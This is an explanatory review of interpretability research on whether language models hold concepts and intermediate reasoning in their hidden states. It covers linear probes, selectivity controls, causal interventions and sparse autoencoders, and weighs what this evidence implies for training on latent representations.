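# Evidence that language models encode concepts and reasoning in their hidden states, and what it implies for training

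## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the actual next token throughout a very large body of text. Between reading one token and predicting the next, the model computes many long lists of numbers, called hidden states. Nobody specifies what these lists should contain. Researchers have searched them for grammar and facts, and more recently for abstract concepts and steps of reasoning. Some now argue that models should train on hidden states as well as on text.

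In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts*, Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) cite emerging evidence that large language models (LLMs) "inherently encode high-level concepts and reasoning processes" in their hidden states. They infer that "replacing discrete language tokens with continuous latent representations", which exist in hidden states without appearing as text, could make reasoning more efficient. They argue that many tokens are superficial, such as "the" or "a", so a model needs a great deal of training to learn high-level reasoning from them. They then ask whether the training objective itself could include concepts, and train models to predict concepts alongside the next token. This method needs a broader conclusion than the fairly narrow one about efficiency that the cited evidence supports.

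The sentence cites three papers. Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, trained models to reproduce in their hidden states the reasoning steps that another model writes out. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested whether ordinary models internally work out the unstated middle answer of a two-step question. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained a model to take its own last hidden state as its next input, instead of a word. Only Yang and colleagues studied what ordinary training had already produced. The other two papers are poor support for the word "inherently" because they taught models to reason in hidden states.

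The idea has since become a common starting point. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys a large literature that treats hidden states as the natural medium for a model's computation. It argues that language is redundant, that squeezing a vector into one token from a fixed vocabulary loses detail, and that writing tokens one at a time is slow. These are reasons to want another medium, but whether today's models already hold concepts and reasoning steps in their hidden states is an empirical question.

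### From tokens to hidden states

A good model continues the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "eight". For simplicity, we treat each of its eleven words as one token. The model first looks up each token's embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. At this stage, "animal" has the same embedding in every sentence. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the OpenAI model from which Tack and colleagues extract their concepts, each vector has 768 numbers.

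The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in that model. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, follow one token on its way up. Its position has a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer does this in two stages:

- Attention brings in information from other positions. The current position forms a query, a vector for the kind of information it needs, and the layer compares the query with a key vector at each position so far. The better the match, the more of that position's content the layer copies into the current stream. This is how the position of "webs" can take in "animal" and "spins".
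- A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately and adds the result.

Leaving out some rescaling, the update at position $t$ in layer $l$ is

$$a_t = h_t^{\,l-1} + \text{Attention}(h_1^{\,l-1},\dots,h_t^{\,l-1}), \qquad h_t^{\,l} = a_t + \text{MLP}(a_t).$$

The vector $h_t^{\,l}$ is the hidden state at position $t$ after layer $l$. With eleven tokens and twelve layers, there are 132 hidden states. Attention uses only the current and earlier positions, which limits where a concept can be found. The hidden states at "animal" could not single out a spider, because "spins webs" comes later.

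For the prediction, the model uses the last layer's hidden state at the last position, the one for "is". It multiplies this vector by a matrix $W$ that has one row per token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad s = W h_t.$$

If the vocabulary were only "eight", "six" and "four", with scores 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the real next token, which is 0.17 if the text continues with "eight" and 2.17 if it continues with "six". Researchers call this objective next-token prediction. It includes no target for the intermediate hidden states, so training changes them only because doing so improves the predictions.

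A model can also write out its reasoning steps before its answer, which is called chain of thought. For example, it might write "The animal that spins webs is a spider. A spider has eight legs." Each written token becomes new input, so "spider" passes through all the model's layers. Without the written steps, the model has to get from "webs" to "eight" within the layers it has. Deng and colleagues use 12 × 3 as an example. A model with a chain of thought writes 6 + 30 and then 36, and a model without one learns to give 36 directly. Their "implicit" version sees the steps in training but afterwards works through them in its hidden states and writes only 36. This can save many tokens, since the written working for multiplying two five-digit numbers takes about seventy.

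### Concepts, reasoning steps and directions

A high-level concept here means a property that inputs can share even when their wording differs. For example, "the animal that spins webs", "the eight-legged hunter on the ceiling" and the French "araignée" all mean a spider. If the hidden states for these phrases share something that the states for phrases about dogs lack, the model has a concept of spiders in this sense.

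When Tack and colleagues describe their method, they use "concept" differently, to mean any active element in the output of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. One such element tracks website addresses. Others may track nothing a person would name, and Beckmann and Queloz warn that some of what a model learns to distinguish will match no human concept. Evidence about concepts in the everyday sense therefore does not necessarily apply to everything a sparse autoencoder finds.

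Reasoning requires an intermediate result and a later computation that uses it. In the running sentence, the intermediate result is "spider", which does not appear in the text. Yang and colleagues call it the bridge entity. The model reasons in this sense if it computes "spider" and then uses it to reach "eight". It might instead take a shortcut, because "legs", "webs" and "eight" often appear together in text. Since either route can produce the correct answer, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

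How would a vector hold a concept at all? The usual working answer is the linear representation hypothesis, which Beckmann and Queloz state as follows: each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and the further a state lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Two dimensions are enough to see the idea. Let the direction for "spider" be (0.6, 0.8), so that a hidden state (x, y) has the spider score 0.6x + 0.8y. These invented states show how it works:

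| Phrase | Hidden state | Spider score |
|---|---|---|
| the animal that spins webs | (1, 5.5) | 5 |
| the eight-legged hunter | (5, 2.5) | 5 |
| the animal that barks | (4, −3) | 0 |
| the animal that purrs | (−4, 3) | 0 |

The two spider phrases have the same score, although their hidden states are quite different. Separating the spiders from the dog and the cat takes both numbers, because the dog's first number, 4, lies between the spiders' 1 and 5, and the cat's second number, 3, lies between the spiders' 2.5 and 5.5.

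A probe is a small classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. An intervention edits the state while the model is running. For example, adding (3, 4) to the dog's state moves it five steps along the spider direction, to (7, 1), and raises its spider score to 5. If later layers use this direction, the model should start to answer that the dog has eight legs.

Real models must represent far more concepts than they have dimensions. The proposed explanation is that the directions for different concepts overlap a little, which causes only modest interference in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. This is still a hypothesis, and a model could represent some concepts in other ways.

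### Three grades of evidence

"Encode" can mean several things. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) reviewed how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation and found three notions: a state that carries information, a state that carries it in a form the system could use, and a state that the system does use. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires information and use, and adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. For example, if a model is asked how many legs an animal has and its hidden state wrongly represents the animal as an ant, the model should answer "six". Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that a belief-like state should remain consistent when a sentence's phrasing or subject matter changes.

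For claims about language models, these demands come down to three grades:

1. The information is readable. A probe or some other tool can recover "spider" from the hidden state.
2. The model uses it. Changing the "spider" part of the state changes the answer in the way one would predict, and changing something else by the same amount does not.
3. It is general. The same direction works for other wordings, in other languages and in tasks that have nothing to do with legs.

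Generality is partly independent of use. A direction could track spiders in forty languages and still play no part in any answer.

A probe can read a property from a network's hidden states even when the property was of no use in the network's training task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only sentence pairs with main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on the networks' sentence vectors could still tell past from present in new sentences. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 82.9% on a comparison network trained on the same number of pairs in mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. In a further test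 on the full data, starting with random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy for that type of network from 82% to 61%. These networks were small and of a design older than the transformer, but a probe on a transformer could also detect a property that the model does not use.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a milder version of the problem in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to give wrong true-or-false answers to factual statements. Then they split an existing truth probe into sparse autoencoder features and compared those with the largest weights in the probe to those that most affected the model's answer. The two lists overlapped by about 12%. Removing features on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features on the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and removing random ones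 flipped 1%. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed, with shared features flipping 12% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The model seems to make some use of the probe-only features, but less than their weights in the probe would suggest.

It is harder to show that a model does not use a property than to show that it does. Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, trained a probe that recognised true statements in the hidden states of Minerva-7B, an Italian model, with 77% accuracy. They then looked at 25 cases in which the model repeated a falsehood from the prompt. Deleting the probe's direction restored none of the correct answers, while deleting the direction for the false word restored 11. They conclude that the truth direction has no causal role, but this result is weak evidence because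 it is not obvious why deleting a truth direction should make a model more truthful. *Refit the Probe* (2026) cautions more generally that deleting a single direction can change a model's behaviour and still leave the property in the hidden state. A targeted edit that changes the answer as predicted is good evidence that the model uses the property, but an edit that changes nothing may not have affected the property at all.

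A probe that doesn't generalize can still look accurate if it is tested on only one kind of sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy when all the statements were affirmative, such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding negated sentences lowered accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had learned something that coincides with truth in affirmative sentences.

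### The premises of the argument

The case for training on hidden states needs more than the sentence from Tack and colleagues provides. Laid out in full, it has six premises:

1. Models that have trained only on next-token prediction hold concepts in their hidden states, in a form that different wordings share. Probes, sparse autoencoders and comparisons across languages bear on this.
2. They also compute intermediate results in their hidden states and use them. The relevant evidence comes from interventions, from two-step questions and from models of artificial worlds whose true state the experimenter knows.
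3. Putting these states into words has a cost. Hao and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written chain of thought are there for fluency and contribute little to the reasoning. Comparisons between written and latent reasoning can test this.
4. Next-token prediction leaves the concepts and intermediate results weaker than they could be, or needs more text than necessary to produce them.
5. Hidden states, or concepts from them, make good training targets. They have to be worth predicting, and training must avoid collapse, the failure in which different inputs receive nearly the same hidden state and prediction becomes easy and useless.
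6. A model that trains on such targets ends up better than one that spends the same data and computation on tokens alone.

Premises 1 and 2 describe existing models, and most of the interpretability literature is about those two premises. Premises 4 to 6 are about what a different training method would do, and someone could accept the results of every published probe and intervention and still reject all three.

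Premises 1 and 4 are in some tension. Beckmann and Queloz argue that next-token prediction should produce concepts without any help, because recognising the same thing under many descriptions makes the next word easier to predict. They even say that a model never learns a distinction that does not improve its predictions, which is hard to reconcile with the tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. Their main point is still plausible, and it weakens the case for new objectives, because the better ordinary training is at producing concepts, the less reason there is to train for them separately. Tack and colleagues could reply that their complaint is about how much training it takes to learn from tokens. Testing that claim requires comparing two training runs, because a probe on a finished model cannot measure how quickly it learned.

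## Reading chosen concepts with trained classifiers

To test whether hidden states hold a concept, a researcher can pick the concept in advance, label some examples and train a probe to predict the labels from the hidden states alone. Most of the evidence for the first premise, that ordinary training produces concepts, began this way. The method requires few resources and often yields high scores, but a high score can have several causes.

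### Building a probe

Suppose the concept is "spider". The researcher then takes four steps:

1. Collect several hundred phrases and label each one 1 if it describes a spider and 0 if it does not.
2. Run every phrase through the language model and save one hidden state from one layer. The usual choice is the last token, because attention can bring in the rest of the phrase by then.
3. Set aside a fifth or so of the phrases and fit a logistic regression to the others.
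4. Count how many of the phrases set aside the probe labels correctly.

The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. For a hidden state $h$, the probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $w$ is a direction, $b$ sets the threshold and $p$ is the probability that the phrase describes a spider. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

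$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

The sum penalises the probe for giving a low probability to the correct label $y_i$. The last term discourages large weights. With the invented two-number states from the previous section, $w$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $b$ = −2.5 give each spider phrase a probability of 92%, and the dog and the cat 8% each.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, so a probe trained on a few hundred examples can often fit any labels, even random ones. Its accuracy on those examples is therefore very weak evidence that the hidden states encode the concept, and the probe has to be judged by its accuracy on the phrases set aside from training.

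For a quantity such as latitude, researchers use ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a probability. They usually report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average.

The classifier needs to be simple because a powerful enough one could detect spiders from the raw text, which contains at least as much information about them as the hidden state does. A linear probe tests more narrowly whether the network has put the property into a form that a weighted sum can read.

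### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract a map of the world from Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They gave the models 39,585 place names, such as "Caspian Sea", saved the hidden state at the last token of each name, and fitted ridge regressions to predict latitude and longitude from these states. For the largest model, R² on unseen names was 0.91. The same method gave 0.84 for the death years of historical figures and only 0.36 for places within New York City. Nonlinear probes did hardly better than linear ones. Scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

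Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the map might be in their probe rather than in the model. The model might have a separate direction for each country and no representation of space, and the probe could then learn from its labels where each country lies. To test this, they excluded whole countries from the probe's training. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. The error rose from 7% to 16%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probe tended to put an excluded country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position, which they took as weak evidence that the model has a real map.

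Later work has challenged the evidence for the map. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same analysis on static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that occur near it, without a network processing the name. Coordinates predicted from these vectors had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.87 for the hidden states of Llama-2-7B. Static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which distinguish places that share a name, reached 0.79. Predictions from Llama-2 were still much more precise, with half falling within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors.

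Most of that R² comes from getting the country right. Barenholtz calculated that always guessing the average coordinates of a place's country would score 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is better than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When the probe's training data left out a whole continent, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average. But Llama-2's vectors do contain some information finer than the country. After Barenholtz removed everything that a linear probe could use to identify the country, a new probe still put places within a country in roughly the right order, with correlations of about 0.55 and 0.53.

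These results weaken the claim that language models contain a map more than the claim that they encode concepts. The hidden states clearly group names by country and century, which are abstract properties that many different names share. But word statistics alone can produce much of the same grouping, so a high score is weak evidence that the network computes anything elaborate.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the same probes with an even simpler baseline, the letters in the name. Counts of short letter sequences predict world coordinates with an R² of 0.61, presumably because spelling gives away the local language. Garg calls this the floor and measures how much of the remaining distance the probe covers:

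$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The largest Llama-2 model scores 0.91, against a floor of 0.61 and a ceiling of 1, so it achieves (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%, of the possible improvement over the floor. For New York City, the floor is 0.33 and the published scores range from 0.22 to 0.36, so those probes may have read little more than borough names and street numbers.

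### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. They wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", along with negated versions, number comparisons and Spanish translations. Their probes read the hidden state at the full stop, where an earlier experiment had suggested that Llama-2 collects information about the whole sentence. They also tested whether the probes transferred to other kinds of statements. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish translations correctly.

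The probes may have been detecting plausible text rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training other probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. These probes did worse than chance at telling true from false on some negated statements, where likely text is often false. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the statement false.

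Garg also tested whether wording alone could explain these results. A classifier that saw only the text of the number comparisons got 97% to 99% of them right, since a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. High accuracy from a truth probe trained and tested on those sentences is therefore very weak evidence that the model encodes truth. But wording does not explain how well the probes transferred to translations. A text classifier trained on the number comparisons scored 49% on the translations, no better than chance, while the published probes scored 97%.

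*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes transfer among several collections of general-knowledge questions but generally fail on new kinds of task. Transfer also depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements classified such statements almost perfectly from the fourth layer onward. Between layers 4 and 10, however, they labeled almost all true negated statements false and almost all false ones true. In the middle layers, they worked on both kinds of statement.

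Early layers may represent whether two things go together, such as Paris and France, while later layers account for the "not". Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change with model size. True and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in the 13-billion-parameter model, but in a common direction in the 70-billion one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also suggests that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe. The failures that Herrmann and Levinstein described may therefore be partly due to small models or early layers. However, these experiments used only uncontroversial, one-sentence factual statements, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

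### What the probe can memorise

A probe can also succeed by memorising words. If "tarantula" appears in both the training and test phrases, the probe can learn to assign the label 1 to that word without finding anything that tarantulas share with other spiders.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, kept that label the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. No concept connects the words that share a label, so the probe can only do well by identifying each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

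Take two invented probes for a property with two equally common values:

| | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Probe B | 85% | 55% | 30 points |

Probe A is more accurate, but it does almost as well when there is no property to find, so memorising words could explain nearly all of its accuracy. Probe B can hardly memorise, so its 85% accuracy is much better evidence that the hidden states themselves group the words by the property. The states behind Probe A may still encode the property, which is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as inconclusive.

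Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, a language model from before the transformer era, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because it made individual words easier to recognise.

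*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the random control task. The English word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the task always gives it the same label, so the task rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble language. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests instead measuring how compactly one could transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule then scores badly even if it ends up accurate.

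Researchers still use the basic idea, with controls suited to the experiment. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of thought will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, one of the controls shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The study scores probes by AUROC, the chance that they rank a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

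A control task and Garg's floor detect different mistakes. A probe that learned the rule "sentences that start with a big number are true" would easily pass the control task, because random labels follow no such rule. Only a comparison with the text, such as Garg's floor, would reveal the mistake.

### Readable and used

None of these checks shows that the model uses the information the probe reads. Marks and Tegmark compared logistic regression with a simpler probe, whose direction is the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average for the false ones. The two kinds of probe were about equally accurate on Spanish translations, but their directions affected the model very differently. Marks and Tegmark trained both on statements about cities, then added each direction to the hidden states of false translations in Llama-2-13B. The logistic regression direction moved the model's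 answers 13% of the way towards those it gives for true translations, while the difference of averages moved them 77% of the way.

Tiwari and colleagues split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B into sparse autoencoder features. The features with the largest weights were mostly not the ones that drove the model's answers. Deleting the probe's whole direction flipped 18% of answers, so the probe did find something the model uses. Removing just 16 features, chosen by both their weight in the probe and how active they were, flipped 17.6%. Removing the 16 features that aligned best with the probe flipped about 6%, although this changed the probe's own score more than removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model. The experiment covers only one layer of one model.

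*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) examines when in training a readable concept starts to affect behaviour. Xun studied Pythia, a set of open models with saved copies from many points in training, and tested six sizes at eight of those points on four families of short tasks. After 1,000 training steps, probes could read the correct answer almost perfectly at every size, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' own answers took far longer to become accurate. In the largest model, their AUROC rose from 0.52, close to guessing, to 0.91 at the end of training.

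Xun then added the probe's direction to the hidden states and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same size. There was no clear difference in 43 of the 48 combinations. In four of the other five, all early in training, adding the probe's direction made the answers worse. The only clear benefit, in the largest model at step 8,000, was gone by step 16,000.

The paper's subtitle describes representations as becoming readable "before they become causal", but in these experiments most of them never became causal. With 48 comparisons at this threshold, chance alone would produce about two apparent effects, so the single positive one is weak evidence. The near-perfect early scores are also a little suspicious, because a model that has barely begun to train and cannot yet do the task has probably not worked out the answer. The classifier may have picked up the answer from the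 wording of the prompts. A small replication on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave similar results with weaker effects.

Models also differ in how well a direction's accuracy in reading a concept matches its effect on the model's output. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied concepts that belong to a larger category, such as Tokyo in Japan or dolphins among the cetaceans. They estimated a direction for each parent category. To test accuracy, they checked whether the hidden state for "Tokyo" pointed most strongly along the direction for "Japan". To test what they call causality, they subtracted the correct parent's direction, added another parent's, and checked whether the model now preferred the new parent. To make memorising harder, they trained and tested on separate branches of each hierarchy, for example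 testing on Asia and Africa after training on the other continents.

| Model | Persons: accuracy | Persons: causality | Organisms: accuracy | Organisms: causality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

On organisms, classifiers predict parent labels more accurately from Qwen3 14B's hidden states than from Llama 3.1 8B's, but Qwen3 14B is much harder to steer. Controls show that the method alone does not produce either score. Shuffling the parent labels brought accuracy below 0.02 in all four models, and random directions almost never changed the preferred parent in Llama 3.1 8B.

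Qwen3 14B probably does use the hierarchy. Sakata and colleagues kept only examples that the models had answered correctly, so something in the network must carry the right category to the output. Their directions probably miss part of what this model uses, or the edit was the wrong size for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions estimated on one subject, such as persons, could often still be used to identify categories in another, but they lost most of their effect on answers there.

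### Right inside, wrong in the answer

A model's wrong answer does not show that its hidden state lacks the right one. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by stipulating that smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained probes only on questions where the prompt and common sense agree, so a probe that had learned common sense would fail when the two conflict. On 80 questions where they conflict, the probes picked the answer that the prompt supports at least 96.9% of the time in every model, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right between 35% and 52.5% of the time. The gap persisted from the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, to the largest, with 72 billion. The probes beat controls with shuffled labels by 30 to 36 points.

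Ding and Zhang interpret this as the model holding an answer that it fails to express. But the prompt's stipulation could also simply leave a readable trace that mostly doesn't affect the output, and their interventions do not settle which explanation is right. In Qwen2.5-7B, they computed a direction from pairs of questions with cause and effect swapped. Deleting it removed 96% of the difference between the model's next-token predictions for the two questions in a pair, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. The model clearly uses the direction for something, but pushing the state along it hardly changed the yes-or-no answers. Copying in the entire hidden state from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers, but that state came from a different prompt, so this is weak evidence about what the original state contained.

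This gap makes it reasonable to hypothesize that training a model to use its existing hidden states better could improve its answers without adding new knowledge. However, a probe trained on the correct answers benefits from labels that are not available when the model produces its output.

### What a probe result supports by itself

If a probe beats a classifier that sees only the text, has high selectivity and works on kinds of sentences it was not trained on, we can say that a weighted sum of the hidden state at that layer and token position tracks the property across the inputs tested. This supports the first premise, as when truth probes transfer from numbers to Spanish translations. Without those checks, a high score may reflect only the wording or what the probe memorized. Even with them, a high score is no evidence for the second premise, because an intermediate result has to feed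 into a later computation and a probe doesn't test whether it does.

A low probe score supports even weaker conclusions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studied a vision transformer, an image model with the same basic design as a language model, that counts objects in simple pictures. In the middle layers, probes could barely read the total from the states at the objects' positions, yet copying those states from one picture to another could change the model's count. In the last layers, probes read the total from the same positions with over 90% accuracy, but copying the states had no effect on the count. Choosing layers by probe accuracy alone would therefore have missed the ones where these states affected the count.

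## Finding concepts without choosing them in advance

A probe learns from labels, so it can only find concepts that a researcher has already thought of, and a model may represent others. For example, early training versions of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines five such cases with a method that describes hidden states in words. The descriptions named the foreign language well before the model wrote anything in it, and suggested that the model took the user for a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not.

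Researchers can score a probe against labels it has not seen. With methods that use no labels, they need another way to tell a real concept from an accidental pattern, and the usual tests have turned out to be easy to pass.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The simplest approach would be to read a hidden state one number at a time and ask what each number tracks. This fails if the model stores more concepts than it has numbers, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the hypothesis as

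$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j, \qquad m \gg n,$$

where $x$ is a hidden state of $n$ numbers, $f_j$ is the direction for concept $j$, and $a_j$ is how strongly that concept is present. Almost all the $a_j$ are zero for any one state.

A space of $n$ dimensions can have at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so a model that gives more than $n$ concepts their own directions must let some of them overlap. Suppose a model with two-number states uses (1, 0) for "spider", (−0.5, 0.87) for "bridge" and (−0.5, −0.87) for "tax". A text about spiders produces the state (3, 0), which scores 3 for "spider" and −1.5 for the other two. If a text is about spiders and bridges equally, the state is (1.5, 2.6) and both concepts score 1.5, half of what each would score alone. If all three concepts are equally present, they cancel to (0, 0), the same state as when none is present.

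Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once. Anthropic researchers argued in 2023 on their interpretability site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, that it can arise during training when each concept useful to a model is rare in the data.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate directions from the hidden states alone. In the top-k version, it computes

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 .$$

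The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every entry in the dictionary a score. The top-k step keeps the $k$ largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ multiplies each remaining score by that entry's direction, then adds the results and a fixed offset $b$. Training adjusts both matrices so that the rebuilt state $\hat{x}$ comes close to the original. Older versions replace the top-k step with a penalty on the sum of the scores.

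A typical dictionary has 64 times as many entries as the hidden state has numbers, with $k$ set to 32. For the smallest GPT-2, that would mean 49,152 entries, of which 32 are active at any token. The entries come without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts in which an entry is most active and guesses what those texts have in common.

Some entries are abstract. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described one in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also in photographs, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responds both to backdoors in computer code and to pictures of hidden cameras. These entries are concepts in the sense used in the first premise, because very different inputs share them. But they were hand-picked from a dictionary of millions, and researchers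 rely on automatic scores to judge the rest.

### The random-network control

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the whole procedure to untrained networks. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced the weights with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting hidden states. A language model then wrote descriptions of 100 entries from each autoencoder. To test each description, they showed the language model texts with certain tokens marked and asked it to judge, from the description alone, whether the entry was active at those tokens.

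In the largest model, the descriptions scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained one. Scores fell nearly to chance in only one control, which gave each token a new random embedding every time the token appeared.

That control suggests that the others all treat each word consistently. Even in a random network, the word "spider" starts from the same vector each time, and the layers scramble it in the same way. A dictionary entry can respond to the scrambled vector, and the description "the word spider" will then be correct and pass the test. Heap and colleagues point out that the autoencoder may be describing the random network faithfully, since such a network only passes words along. Even so, a good score is not evidence that training produced the concept.

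The trained networks did differ from the random ones in how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread grew from layer to layer, so later entries depended less on any one word. In the random networks, entries mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. This is better evidence for learned concepts than the description scores are, though an entry could respond to many tokens without representing a coherent concept.

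Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that the problem is wider, because probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks. Their title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity that predicted the emotions in the pictures. They recommend testing every explanation against an explicit alternative, as drug trials test a drug against a placebo.

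Korznikov and colleagues built artificial hidden states, each a list of 100 numbers, by summing about 20 directions from a known set of 3,200. They then trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on these states with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all directions were equally common, the top-k kind recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the states. When some directions were much more common than others, which is closer to real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance. The top-k kind recovered 43% of the directions and the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

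Random directions overlap about five times as much in the 100 dimensions of these artificial states as in the 2,304 of Gemma-2-2B, so the result may exaggerate how much sparse autoencoders miss in a real model. It still shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct states well even when most of its dictionary is wrong, and that rare concepts are the most likely to be missing.

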